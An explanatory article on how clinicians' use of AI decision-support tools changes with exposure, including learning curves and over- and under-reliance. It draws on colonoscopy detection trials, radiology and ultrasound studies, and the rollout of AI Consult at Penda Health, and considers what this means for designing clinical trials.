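# How clinicians' use of AI changes with exposure, and what that means for clinical trials

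## How clinical AI is tested in stages, and why the clinician is part of what is tested

Clinical decision support software gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. Some tools mark suspicious areas on a scan, while others estimate a patient's risk or propose a treatment. Many now use artificial intelligence (AI), which here usually means a model that has learned to recognise a pattern, such as the look of a tumour, from thousands of labelled examples.

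Clinicians use a clinical AI tool differently after a year than in their first week. Their exposure to the tool is how much they have used it, measured in cases or in time since first use. Researchers test these tools in stages over several years, and clinicians at different stages have different amounts of exposure. A benefit seen in new users may grow, shrink or disappear once they have used the tool on a thousand patients.

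### AI-assisted colonoscopy

Colonoscopy is one of the best-studied examples. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, a pooled analysis from 2026, covered 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients. In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) passes a thin, flexible tube with a camera through the rectum and along the large intestine, and watches the lining on a screen. The endoscopist looks for growths on the lining called polyps, and especially for adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer over several years. Removing adenomas prevents cancers, but endoscopists miss 20% to 26% of them in routine practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, a review from the same year.

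Computer-aided detection (CADe) software marks suspected lesions on an image or live video. The first AI device of this kind that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised for colonoscopy was GI Genius, developed by Cosmo. The device sits between the camera's video processor and the screen. When its software detects a possible polyp, it places a green square over the spot on the live picture and plays a short, quiet sound. The endoscopist then looks more closely and removes the tissue, samples it or moves on. GI Genius does not diagnose or suggest treatment. When the FDA (2026) cleared an updated version, the indications for use still described the device as "not intended to replace clinical decision making".

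Researchers usually judge CADe by the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. An endoscopist who finds adenomas in 60 of 200 patients has an ADR of 30%. A patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one.

The rate matters because patients of doctors with a low ADR develop more colorectal cancer afterwards. The evidence comes largely from *Adenoma detection rate and risk of colorectal cancer and death* (2014), which analysed 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 gastroenterologists whose rates ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. In each year of follow-up, 9.8 per 10,000 patients developed colorectal cancer if their doctor was in the fifth with the lowest rates, compared with 4.8 per 10,000 if their doctor was in the fifth with the highest. Each additional percentage point of ADR was associated with a 3% lower risk, but doctors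 who find more adenomas may differ in other ways too. Researchers in Poland therefore followed 146,860 patients for a median of six years to see what happens when a doctor's rate goes up. NEJM Clinician's *The first study to directly link improvement in the adenoma detection rate* reports that they linked such improvement to lives saved. Professional bodies now set minimum rates of 25% in Europe and, since 2024, 35% in the United States, according to *Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic*.

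ADR is still a stand-in for what patients care about. *Augmentation or erosion*, another 2026 review, describes two trials in which CADe raised ADR from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%, but neither trial measured cancers or deaths. The 3% figure cannot safely be applied to the extra adenomas that software finds, because these tend to be small. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,356 participants and found a significant gain only in an exploratory subgroup of people with a positive stool test. Very small adenomas accounted for that gain, and these patients ended up with more intensive follow-up schedules.

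### From stored data to routine use

Developers first run the software on stored recordings in which experts have already labelled the polyps, and check whether it finds them. The results do not affect any patient's care. For GI Genius, the FDA file lists results on 150 videos containing 338 polyps. The software marked 60% of the frames (single video images) that showed a polyp, and wrongly marked 1.8% of the frames that did not. Because most of a colonoscopy video shows no polyp, about a quarter of the frames that the software marked were false alarms. The file also reports, per patient, 97 bursts of false marks shorter than half a second and 10 longer ones. A test on recordings can count these bursts, but it cannot show how an endoscopist responds to them over a full day of work.

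An early live evaluation is a small study in which clinicians first use the tool on real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in the DECIDE-AI guideline, *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, say such studies should check safety, usefulness at small scale and how people work with the tool, and prepare for larger trials. One example is EndoMind, a CADe system that a group at University Hospital Würzburg in Germany developed and released free for research. Lux, Banck and colleagues (2022), in *Pilot study of a new freely available computer-aided polyp detection system*, had experienced endoscopists at four centres use it in 41 colonoscopies. The software marked all 66 polyps that the researchers identified, 29 of them adenomas, typically within about an eighth of a second of the polyp's appearance. Users rated its usability 96.3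 out of 100, though some found the false marks distracting. The ADR was 41.5%.

We can't tell from the 41.5% rate whether the tool helped, because the pilot had no comparison group of similar patients whom the same doctors examined without it. Quan, Wei and colleagues (2022) also used an AI tool on all 300 of their patients in *Clinical evaluation of a real-time artificial intelligence-based polyp detection system*. This is reasonable at that stage, and Vasey and colleagues treat comparison groups as optional in early studies, which have other purposes and are usually too small to establish whether a tool works. The EndoMind pilot's rate comes from 17 of 41 patients, and by the usual formula the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 57%.

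A definitive trial is meant to settle whether the tool helps. It is a large comparative study that usually assigns patients at random, so that the groups differ only by chance and by the tool. The Würzburg group next ran a randomised trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* (Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues, 2026). It analysed 914 patients from five German outpatient centres. The adenoma detection rate was 34.5% with EndoMind and 32.9% without it.

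The difference of 1.6 percentage points is the trial's effect estimate, the measured difference in outcome between care with the tool and care without it. Researchers report it with a 95% confidence interval, a range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. If they repeated the study many times and calculated the interval the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. In the EndoMind trial the interval ran from –4.5 to 7.7 points, so the data were consistent with no effect, a modest harm or a worthwhile gain. The researchers had planned for a gain of 9 points, and they calculated afterwards that confirming an effect as small as the one they observed would take more than 6,000 patients in each group.

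Pooling many trials narrows the confidence interval. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* cites a 2024 analysis of 44 trials in which the ADR rose from 36.7% to 44.7%, a ratio of 1.21 (confidence interval 1.15 to 1.28). The EndoMind result is among the more disappointing in this literature, and the upper end of its confidence interval is just below the average gain of eight percentage points.

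The two EndoMind studies also show why a trial needs a comparison group from the same population. Over a third of the pilot's patients had come because of symptoms, while almost all of the trial's patients were there for screening or follow-up, so adenomas may not have been equally common in the two groups. The gap of nearly nine points between the pilot's 41.5% and the later control group's 32.9% therefore can't be assumed to be the tool's effect.

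After a hospital buys the tool, it still has to be shown that the benefit lasts with ordinary doctors and patients and no researchers present. The results so far are less favourable than those of the pooled trials. Lux and colleagues cite several recent studies, some done after hospitals had adopted CADe in routine practice, that did not reproduce a significant rise in ADR. They call for large registries to monitor the systems in use. Guidelines also disagree. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy gives CADe a weak recommendation, while a guideline in the *British Medical Journal* advises against it.

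### Clinician and tool as one unit

This order of evidence resembles the one for drugs, where small safety studies come before large comparative trials. Doctors can choose the wrong dose or patient, but the drug itself acts the same way whoever prescribes it and however many times they have prescribed it before. A green square on a screen helps the patient only if the endoscopist notices it, judges it correctly and removes the tissue. A study of an advisory tool therefore measures the clinician and the tool together.

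Vasey and colleagues call the interactions between AI systems, users and their surroundings "defining components" of how well the tool can work. They conclude that the clinicians in a study are participants, just as the patients are, because a user's experience can change the result. They also compare the difficulties of early AI evaluation to those of testing a new operation, where researchers have to consider the surgeon's characteristics too.

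A little arithmetic shows how the parts combine. Take all the adenomas in a group of patients, and let

- *m* be the share that the endoscopist would miss when working alone;
- *s* be the share of those missed adenomas that the software marks;
- *a* be the share of those marks on which the endoscopist acts;
- *l* be the share of all adenomas that the endoscopist would have found alone but overlooks with the tool on.

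The tool then changes the share of adenomas found by

gain = *m* × *s* × *a* – *l*

Suppose that an endoscopist working alone misses a quarter of adenomas and that the software marks 80% of those. If the endoscopist acts on nine in ten of these marks and overlooks no adenomas they would have found alone, the gain is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 18 percentage points. Now suppose that, after many false alarms, the same endoscopist acts on only half of the correct marks and has become slightly less watchful, so that *l* is 3%. The gain drops to 7 points, although the software is the same. The gain in ADR would be smaller in both cases, because many of the extra adenomas belong to patients in whom the endoscopist finds another one anyway. Three of the four quantities depend on the clinician. Only *s* describes the software's performance, and it changes mainly when the maker releases an update or the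 patients differ.

In the pilot, EndoMind marked every known polyp, yet the trial showed no clear benefit. One reason may be that the pilot could not count polyps that neither the endoscopist nor the researchers recognised on the video. Another may be a small *m*, since the pilot's users estimated that the software found only 46% of the polyps it detected before they did. All the trial's examiners had more than ten years of experience, and those whose ADR was below 25% in the control group gained 5.9 points with the tool, compared with 0.9 points for the others. That comparison included only nine examiners and had very wide intervals, so it is at most a hint that the software helps some doctors more than others.

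### The same clinician at three levels of exposure

If the result depends on the clinician, it also depends on when researchers observe the clinician. Clinicians' performance may improve with exposure to the AI for some time before it levels off (the learning curve), and their willingness to act on the AI's marks may also change.

Suppose an endoscopist performs 40 colonoscopies a month. She joins a three-month early study in which she uses an AI tool on every patient, then works without it for three months while researchers prepare a trial. The trial lasts two years and assigns half of her patients to the tool. Afterwards, the hospital switches the tool on for everyone.

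| Period | Months since first use | Colonoscopies with the tool, start to end | At the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early live evaluation | 1–3 | 0 to 120 | 60 |
| Definitive trial | 7–30 | 120 to 600 | 360 |
| First year of routine use | 31–42 | 600 to 1,080 | 840 |

The doctor and the software are the same in every row, but she is around her 60th case with the tool in the early study and around her 360th in the trial. The trial's single effect estimate also averages over everything that happens between case 120 and case 600. These differences matter only if her responses to the marks drift. In that case, each study can be accurate and still describe a level of exposure she has since passed.

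Clinicians in real trials do not always get this much exposure. In the EndoMind trial, 10 examiners did 452 colonoscopies with the tool between them over about a year. That is about 45 each, which the endoscopist in the example would reach in five weeks. A trial's length in months is therefore a poor guide to its clinicians' exposure, and even a large trial can be testing clinicians who are almost beginners with the tool. When a trial recruits doctors who were not in the pilot, their exposure starts at zero, whatever the pilot's users had learned.

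Early estimates can also remain in use for a long time. Cosmo's 2026 submission to the FDA still relies on the clinical validation in the original GI Genius file. The FDA based that first authorisation partly on a randomised trial in Italy. The trial's main analysis covered 263 patients and found adenomas or cancers in 55.1% of those examined with the device and 42.0% of those examined without it. Some endoscopists have now used GI Genius for years, which nobody in a trial of a new device could have done.

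## The learning curve: what clinicians gain by working with an AI tool

A learning curve plots performance against exposure. Surgical researchers began to study learning curves because trials of new operations often compared a technique that surgeons were still learning with one they had used for years. Cook, Ramsay and Fayers (2004), in *Statistical evaluation of learning curve effects in surgical trials*, discussed how to display such a curve and how to allow for it when analysing a trial. They described it by three features:

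- the starting level, which is performance at first use;
- the rate, which is how quickly performance improves;
- the plateau, which is the level at which performance stops changing.

In *Assessment of learning curves in complex surgical interventions*, Papachristofi, Jenkins and Sharples (2016) added a fourth feature, the number of operations needed to reach the plateau.

The endoscopist from the previous section can illustrate all four. Suppose that in her first cases with a CADe tool she acts on 60% of the correct marks, and that with enough practice she would act on 90%. Suppose also that each case closes 2% of the remaining gap. After *n* cases, the percentage of correct marks on which she acts is

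90 – 30 × 0.98ⁿ

That gives 81% after 60 cases and almost exactly 90% after 360. Most of the improvement comes early, as on most learning curves. The formula never quite reaches 90%, so the time to plateau depends on how small a gap we accept. If we accept one percentage point, she reaches the plateau after about 170 cases, or a little over four months at her usual pace. Papachristofi and colleagues instead used a curve that levels off at a specific case and estimated which case that was.

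They tried this on 727 consecutive patients who had a high-risk operation for blocked lung arteries at the UK's national referral centre between 1997 and 2011. Three surgeons did all the operations, and the measure of performance was the share of patients who died in hospital. One surgeon seemed to reach his plateau after 21 operations and another after about 125. But the faster learner was the last to join, and a senior colleague selected and supervised more than 50 of his early cases, compared with only seven of the slower learner's. A person's learning curve therefore also reflects which patients they treat and how experienced their team is.

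Deaths worked as a measure of learning in this case because the operation is dangerous. Most serious outcomes are too rare to trace one person's progress, so surgical studies often use operating time or blood loss instead. Detection rates are only slightly better for this purpose. If an endoscopist finds adenomas in 35% of 120 patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 44%, which is too wide to reliably detect a real improvement of five points.

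### Operating the software

Clinicians working with AI tools may learn to operate the software, to fit it into their work, and to recognise where it errs. Operating the software is the closest to surgical skill, but most advisory tools take little skill to operate. An endoscopist using CADe, for example, switches it on and watches the same screen as before.

AI-guided ultrasound is different because the software directs the user towards the right view of an organ, so the user learns a manual skill, as a surgeon does, while also following advice. *Use of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices in Performing Focused Assessment With Sonography in Trauma* compared 30 novices, 15 with AI guidance and 15 without, who each made ten scans. With guidance, 84% of the scans were of acceptable quality, compared with 68% without it. Guidance also lengthened the examination by about 14 seconds, mostly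 in the first few rounds, which suggests that novices get used to this kind of software quickly.

Two smaller studies give a mixed picture of how soon the benefit appears. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant Window Acquisition* tested 24 trainees on a standard view of the upper abdomen and found no gain at first use. In *Learning curve analysis of artificial intelligence-assisted ultrasound*, 21 trainees learned to find a nerve behind the knee. Those with AI help reached a turning point after about 12 attempts, while those without it had not reached one after 15. This was a pilot, and its researchers call the turning point exploratory. Trainees may not keep such a gain without the tool. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, inexperienced doctors found more polyps with CADe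 but had no clear gain left after it was removed.

### Fitting it into the work

Clinicians also have to decide when to look at the software's output and what to do when it differs from their own judgment. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who had used AI on chest X-rays every day for four years. Several described the same routine of reading the film, forming a first opinion, looking at the AI's findings, and going back to the film where the two differ.

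Surgical teams learn in a similar way. Papachristofi and colleagues thought the last surgeon in their study learned fastest partly because the hospital had by then become good at the operation and the care around it. A new radiologist who joins a department with an established routine may likewise skip much of the learning her colleagues did.

In *Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory*, Deman, Broeckx and colleagues (2025) describe how a department in Antwerp introduced software for prostate biopsies. The software partly fills in the report, and the pathologist corrects and approves it. After what they call a short adaptation period, the laboratory reported results sooner and ordered fewer extra tests on the tissue. This is one laboratory's account of its first year, so we can't separate the effect of the pathologists' learning from that of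 improvements to the computer systems.

### Learning where it errs

Learning what errors an AI tool makes has no close equivalent in surgery, because a scalpel doesn't give advice that the surgeon could wrongly accept. The nearest counterpart may be learning which patients suit an operation.

The Thai radiologists said they had learned which findings their software often gets wrong, such as false alarms from nipple shadows and heart monitor wires, and now recheck those more carefully. They also said they move faster through the kinds of findings the software does well on. At about 31 films a day and 250 working days a year, each would have read about 31,000 films in four years. That is far more exposure than in the EndoMind trial, where each examiner did about 45 colonoscopies with the tool.

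The interviews are good evidence that experienced users believe they have learned the software's errors, but they don't show that the radiologists are right. Each interview lasted 20 to 30 minutes, and nobody measured accuracy or gave the participants a common set of films. The researchers recruited only radiologists with at least three years of AI use, so they heard from no beginners and probably from few people who had given up on the software. All 11 had four years of use, so the interviews can't show how long the learning took.

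This learning is also likely to be lopsided. A radiologist can recognise a false alarm as soon as she looks at the marked spot and sees, for example, a nipple shadow. If the software fails to mark a tumour and she misses it too, she won't find out that day and may never find out. She can therefore become expert in the software's false alarms while learning little about what it misses. Most of the errors that the radiologists described were indeed false alarms.

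Feedback could correct some of this. The Antwerp laboratory showed pathologists their own reports beside the AI's rating of how likely cancer was, and the pathologists said this helped them understand the tool. The comparison can reveal disagreements, but finding a mistake that the pathologist and the software both made requires a later biopsy or an independent expert.

### Six months with a tumour-board tool

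Ivashchuk and Hovornyan (2026), in *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board*, followed clinicians over time. A tumour board is a meeting at which specialists agree on a cancer patient's diagnosis and treatment. Smaller hospitals often lack one, so the researchers gave an AI tool to 37 surgeons, gynaecologists and family doctors in general and rural hospitals. The doctor enters the patient's details and a question, and a language model proposes a plan from published guidelines. The model scores how well the plan fits the guidelines, and the tool withholds any plan that scores below 80%.

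The doctors reported how long they took to settle on a treatment plan:

| Time to decide | Before AI (37 doctors) | Start of AI use (37) | 3 months (35) | 6 months (34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 minutes | 0% | 16.2% | 40.0% | 67.7% |
| 30 to 60 minutes | 78.4% | 75.7% | 60.0% | 32.3% |
| Over 60 minutes | 21.6% | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |

This looks like a learning curve with a low starting level and a steady rate. The share of fast decisions was still climbing at six months, so the study didn't reach a plateau. The loss of the three doctors who dropped out can't explain the rise, because even if all three had stayed and remained slow, the share would have gone from 38% at three months to 62% at six.

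The study had no comparison group of similar doctors working without the tool over the same months, so it cannot show why reported times fell. The doctors may have learned to use the tool, become more familiar with cancer guidelines, or seen simpler patients later on. They may also have given lower estimates as they came to like the tool, since the times were self-reported in a questionnaire and not measured. A comparison group would have let the researchers subtract improvement due to guideline familiarity or simpler patients, but it would not have removed any bias in the doctors' own estimates.

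Two other details make it hard to dismiss explanations other than learning. The doctors treated 149 study patients between them, about four each, so they had very little practice if they used the tool only on those patients. And while reported times fell, the share of doctors who agreed that AI saves time went from 62.9% to 58.8%. That is a difference of only two doctors, but one would expect the share to rise if the tool had become much faster to use. The share who rated the tool easy to use did rise, from 68.6% to 97.1%.

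The study also provides little evidence on whether the doctors made better decisions. The researchers counted how often patients' diagnoses and plans later changed in the groups that involved a tumour board or the AI alone, but reported no such figures for these 37 doctors.

### When results by order mislead

The most direct evidence of learning would be accuracy or speed reported session by session. *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* (Wright, Soh and colleagues, 2026) comes close. Ten nurses, doctors and Aboriginal health workers in rural Australia who had never done a heart ultrasound scanned 181 patients with AI guidance. The odds of a complete, usable scan were 2.86 times as high from a user's 11th scan onwards as in the first ten.

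That apparent learning partly reflects who did the scanning. Only 74 of the 181 scans fell within a user's first ten, so some of the ten users did fewer than ten scans. The later scans came only from users who kept going. If those users were better from the start, later scans would look better even if nobody had improved. When Wright and colleagues accounted for who had made each scan, the number of scans no longer had a clear effect (odds ratio 0.71, confidence interval 0.48 to 1.06). With only ten users, this analysis can't rule out learning either.

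Reader studies, in which doctors interpret stored images with and without software, have a different problem because the doctors may see the same images more than once. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read every chest film four times, first without software and then with it in each of two sessions a month apart. The analysis did not adjust for reading order or repeated exposure, so a radiologist who did better on the second reading may simply have benefited from a second look. To measure learning, a reader study would need new films of similar difficulty in each session, separate results for each session, and ideally a second group of readers without the software.

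Performance can also get worse with repetition. In *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, the adenoma detection rate with computer-aided detection fell from 49.9% in the first three procedures of the day to 39.9% in later ones, but it stayed stable without computer-aided detection.

### Faster but no more accurate

Reader studies that compare work with and without AI often find that clinicians are faster with it but no more accurate. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, median reading time fell from 6.0 to 3.0 seconds with AI, with no significant change in diagnostic accuracy. In *Development and evaluation of a deep incremental learning system for mammography image analysis*, four radiologists read 19.5% faster with AI. Their average accuracy score rose from 0.769 to 0.800, but with so few readers that difference could easily be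 chance. Neither comparison tracks the same readers from early to late use, but the same pattern could develop over months.

Speed and accuracy are best treated as separate learning curves, each with its own starting level and plateau. Papachristofi and colleagues warn that a shorter operation isn't necessarily better, because haste can cause complications. Similarly, a clinician who reads faster with AI may have learned where checking is unnecessary, or she may have stopped checking.

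Researchers can't always tell these apart from overall accuracy. Imagine 100 cases in which the software is right about 90 and wrong about 10. In her first month, a radiologist wrongly overrules it on 3 of the 90 and catches 5 of its 10 errors, so she gets 92 cases right. A year later she never overrules it wrongly but catches only 2 of its errors, so she still gets 92 right. She is faster and just as accurate, but she misses three more of the software's errors. If those three are cancers, and her three wrong decisions to overrule it had led to unnecessary follow-up scans, patients are worse off. To see this change, researchers would have to report results separately for cases the software got right and cases it got wrong.

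### A plateau below the desired level

Practice doesn't always lead to competence. Papachristofi and colleagues asked experts what death rate a fully trained surgeon should reach, and the answers ranged from 2% to 5%. One surgeon's estimated death rate levelled off at 6.7%, although he had probably not finished learning. If a surgeon's performance settles below the required level, they suggest more training before a definitive trial. They also describe a looser approach, which would admit surgeons once their performance is stable and accept that some are better than others.

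When a clinician's performance with an AI tool plateaus at a low level, the right response depends on the cause. In the earlier example, the endoscopist working alone misses a quarter of adenomas, and the software marks 80% of those. If she acts on every correct mark and still finds everything she would have found alone, she finds 95% of adenomas. If she acts on only half the correct marks, she finds 85%. Training could close that ten-point gap, but not the remaining 5%, which neither she nor the software detects. Finding those adenomas would require better software or a better examination technique.

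The mammography study shows that the choice of benchmark also matters. The radiologists scored 0.800 with AI, which was at least as good as their unaided reading. But the software alone scored 0.900, which means they were rejecting a good deal of correct advice. The study observed them only briefly, so we can't tell whether 0.800 was their starting level or their plateau.

### After a software update

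Surgeons usually learn a procedure that has stopped changing. *Surgical trial design for incorporating the effects of learning* describes the common view that an operation should be stable before a definitive trial begins. AI software, however, may change at any time, sometimes without any visible sign. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan, for instance, built their tool so that its developers could replace individual parts without affecting the rest.

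When an update changes what the software marks, most of what a clinician has learned still applies, including how to operate the tool and when to consult it. But what she knows about its errors may now be wrong, which can be worse than knowing nothing. Suppose that in every thousand films, the old version marked 20 nipple shadows and one real nodule in the same area. A radiologist who learned to dismiss such marks at a glance would miss one nodule. If the new version ignores nipple shadows and correctly marks four nodules there, the same habit would miss all four, and she would do worse than a newcomer who checked every mark.

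The closest surgical parallel is the surgeon with the 6.7% estimate, who stopped doing the operation for four years. His results were worse when he returned, though not as bad as when he first started, and he seems to have gone through a second learning period. Papachristofi and colleagues concluded that the number of past operations is not enough to establish expertise, and that how recent they were also matters. The parallel is imperfect because the surgeon had lost a skill, while the radiologist still has hers and is using it with software that has changed.

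One of the AI developers whom Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed wanted training every time a hospital installs new software. This is an opinion, but the reasoning above supports it, especially if the training includes examples of the new version's errors. The same reasoning also suggests counting a clinician's cases both since first use and since the last update that changed the software's marks. At worst, the endoscopist would have to repeat her 170-case learning curve after each such update. With two a year, she would spend about four months of every six still learning.

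## Reliance: when clinicians follow AI advice, and how that moves in the first months

A clinician who has learned where an AI tool errs still has to decide in each case whether to follow its advice. Reliance is the degree to which her decisions follow that advice, and researchers can observe it because it is behaviour. Trust is an attitude, the belief that the tool will help her when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Uptake means only that she opens the tool.

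Clinicians' trust in an AI tool, their uptake of it and their reliance on its advice often don't match. A doctor can say in a survey that she trusts a tool she never opens, and a hospital can report that its staff open a tool in most visits without knowing whether anyone acts on its advice. Questionnaires measure trust and system logs measure uptake, but measuring reliance takes more work.

### Decide, see the advice, decide again

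Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, and over-reliance is following wrong advice. To classify a decision, researchers need to know what the clinician would have decided without the tool. If a dermatologist and a tool both call a mole harmless, researchers can't tell from their agreement whether she relied on the tool, because she may have reached that answer by herself.

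The usual solution is to ask for two decisions. The clinician looks at the case and answers, sees the tool's advice, and answers again. When the answers are numbers, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer – first answer) / (advice – first answer)

Suppose a doctor rates a mole 40 on a scale from 0 (certainly benign) to 100 (certainly malignant). An AI tool rates it 80, and she changes her rating to 50. She has moved 10 of the 40 points between them, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The measure doesn't account for whether the advice was right.

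This design may understate reliance on tools that show their output from the start, as computer-aided detection does in colonoscopy, because clinicians who have already committed to an answer may be slower to give it up.

### What switching is worth

The two-decision design leads to a simple formula for how much a tool changes accuracy. Take a task with two possible answers, such as benign or malignant. When the clinician and the tool are both right or both wrong, they have given the same answer, and the advice gives her no reason to change. Only the disagreements matter. Let

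- *p*₁ be the share of all cases in which the clinician is wrong and the tool is right;
- *p*₂ be the share in which the clinician is right and the tool is wrong;
- *s*₁ be how often she switches to the tool's answer when the tool is right and she is wrong;
- *s*₂ be how often she switches when she is right and the tool is wrong.

Each switch in the *p*₁ cases turns an error into a correct answer, and each switch in the *p*₂ cases does the opposite. So

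net change in accuracy = *p*₁ × *s*₁ – *p*₂ × *s*₂

Imagine a tool for which *p*₁ is 10% and *p*₂ is 6%, and three clinicians who respond to it differently:

| Clinician | Switches to right advice (*s*₁) | Switches to wrong advice (*s*₂) | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 30% | 10% | 3.0 points | 0.6 points | 2.4 points |
| Discerning user | 70% | 20% | 7.0 points | 1.2 points | 5.8 points |
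| Over-reliant user | 95% | 90% | 9.5 points | 5.4 points | 4.1 points |

The tool stayed the same throughout. A clinician who copied its every answer would gain 4 points, the gap between the tool's accuracy and her own (*p*₁ – *p*₂). The over-reliant user gains little more than that. The discerning user becomes more accurate than the tool because she keeps her own answer in most of the cases where she is right and the tool is wrong.

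The three rows could also describe one clinician at different times. If she starts out doubtful, learns what errors the tool makes and later stops checking its advice (a form of automation bias), her gain rises from 2.4 to 5.8 points, then falls to 4.1. More reliance helps only while it corrects more errors than it introduces. Compared with the discerning user, the over-reliant user has 2.5 points more corrected errors but 4.2 points more new ones.

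The harm from over-reliance also depends on how accurate the clinician is. If the two shares are swapped, so that *p*₁ is 6% and *p*₂ is 10%, she is more accurate than the tool. The sceptic then gains 0.8 points and the discerning user gains 2.2, while the over-reliant user loses 3.3.

The overall gain scales with how often the clinician uses the tool. If the discerning user opens it in only 47% of cases, and those cases are typical, her overall gain falls from 5.8 to 2.7 points.

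### Dermatologists who rarely switched

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) ran the two-decision design online with 223 dermatologists, recruited mainly through the German professional association and with an average of 15 years of experience. Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, saw the AI's rating, and could then change their own. The researchers told them the AI was about 80% accurate and had it give wrong advice on 5 of the 24 images.

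Average accuracy went from 63% to 65% in the published summary, though the mean gain was only 1 percentage point. The underlying counts explain the mismatch as rounding, since they give 63.9% before the advice and 64.9% after it. They also allow us to fill in the formula:

| Situation | Decisions (of 5,352) | Switched to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right | 1,384 (*p*₁ = 25.9%) | 139 (*s*₁ = 10.0%) |
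| Doctor right, AI wrong | 569 (*p*₂ = 10.6%) | 82 (*s*₂ = 14.4%) |

The formula gives a gain of about 1.1 points (2.6 – 1.5). This differs slightly from the measured gain because the doctor changed her verdict in nine of the roughly 3,400 decisions where the AI had agreed with her. A second look by itself therefore hardly ever changed an answer.

Accuracy rose by 3 points when the advice was right and fell by 7 when it was wrong. The doctors were still more accurate overall with the tool because right advice was almost four times as common as wrong advice. If they had reacted the same way to a tool that was right less than about 69% of the time, they would have been less accurate than without it.

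These dermatologists look extremely sceptical of the AI, since they would have scored 79% by copying it every time. But part of the gap between their score and 79% comes from the scoring. Küper and colleagues counted any rating between 41 and 60 as wrong, so an undecided doctor was marked wrong, and one who moved from 20 to 50 after seeing correct advice got no credit. They also chose the AI's errors at random, whereas real software tends to fail on particular kinds of image, which a doctor might learn to recognise.

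It isn't clear that the doctors could tell good advice from bad. They moved their ratings further towards correct advice than towards wrong advice, by a statistically significant but very small amount. Yet when the AI contradicted them, they switched verdicts more often when it was wrong (14%) than when it was right (10%). They had little chance to learn the difference, because they found out which advice had been wrong only after the last image. The experiment therefore shows how experienced doctors behave in their first few dozen cases with a tool, but not how they behave after a thousand.

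Dermatologists who reported more trust in the AI on the questionnaires were more likely to switch to correct advice, but less likely to keep their own correct answer when the AI was wrong. Trust seems to have raised both *s*₁ and *s*₂. A campaign that only makes clinicians trust a tool more could therefore move them from the first row of the invented example towards the third without passing through the second.

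### Relying on a tool and liking it less

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician in the UK to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image by eye. Sonographers normally measure the fetus, so this task was less familiar to them than judging skin lesions is to dermatologists. Each participant judged 65 images in each of three stages: alone, then with an AI model's estimate, then with the estimate and an explanation that compared parts of the scan with earlier images.

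On average, the clinicians' estimates were off by 23.5 days when they worked alone and by 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimate. Adding explanations reduced the error to 14.3 days, a further change that could easily be due to chance. The model alone was off by 9.4 days, so here too most participants would have done better by copying it.

Because no estimate of age is exactly right, Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate if a clinician used the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than her own, or kept her own when the model's was further away. By that standard, about 66% of decisions were appropriate when clinicians saw only the model's estimate, and 69% when they also saw explanations.

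These clinicians followed the advice far more than the dermatologists did, with an average weight of advice of 0.65 compared with about 0.1. Individuals varied widely. Two participants agreed with the model on every image in both AI stages, while another agreed on 29% in the first and 37% in the second. When explanations were added, one participant's agreement rose from 49% to 98% and another's fell from 97% to 69%. The researchers did not find that participants' age, experience or earlier opinions of AI predicted who would benefit from the explanations.

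Before and after the study, the participants rated how comfortable they would be using such software for this purpose in their own practice. The average fell from 4.30 to 3.50 out of 5, even though they had relied on the model and made smaller errors during the study. Several comments pointed to the explanations, which did not match how the clinicians judge a scan, and one participant wrote that they "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". The fall may be partly luck, since there were only ten participants and the result was just inside the usual threshold for significance, but it is still a reason to be cautious about inferring reliance from a questionnaire.

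### Penda Health: opening the tool

Neither experiment followed clinicians for months. The longest record that does comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised year of practice but is not a doctor. In February 2024 Penda added AI Consult to its electronic records. Officers could click a button to send their notes for the current visit to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and get written feedback on the diagnosis, tests or treatment.

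Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, analysed the logs of 258,106 visits over the first eight months, during which AI use rose from 4% to 47% of visits. Monthly requests from staff grew slowly at first, from 1,871 in February to 3,164 in April, then faster, to 8,858 in June and 20,085 in September, when they were still rising.

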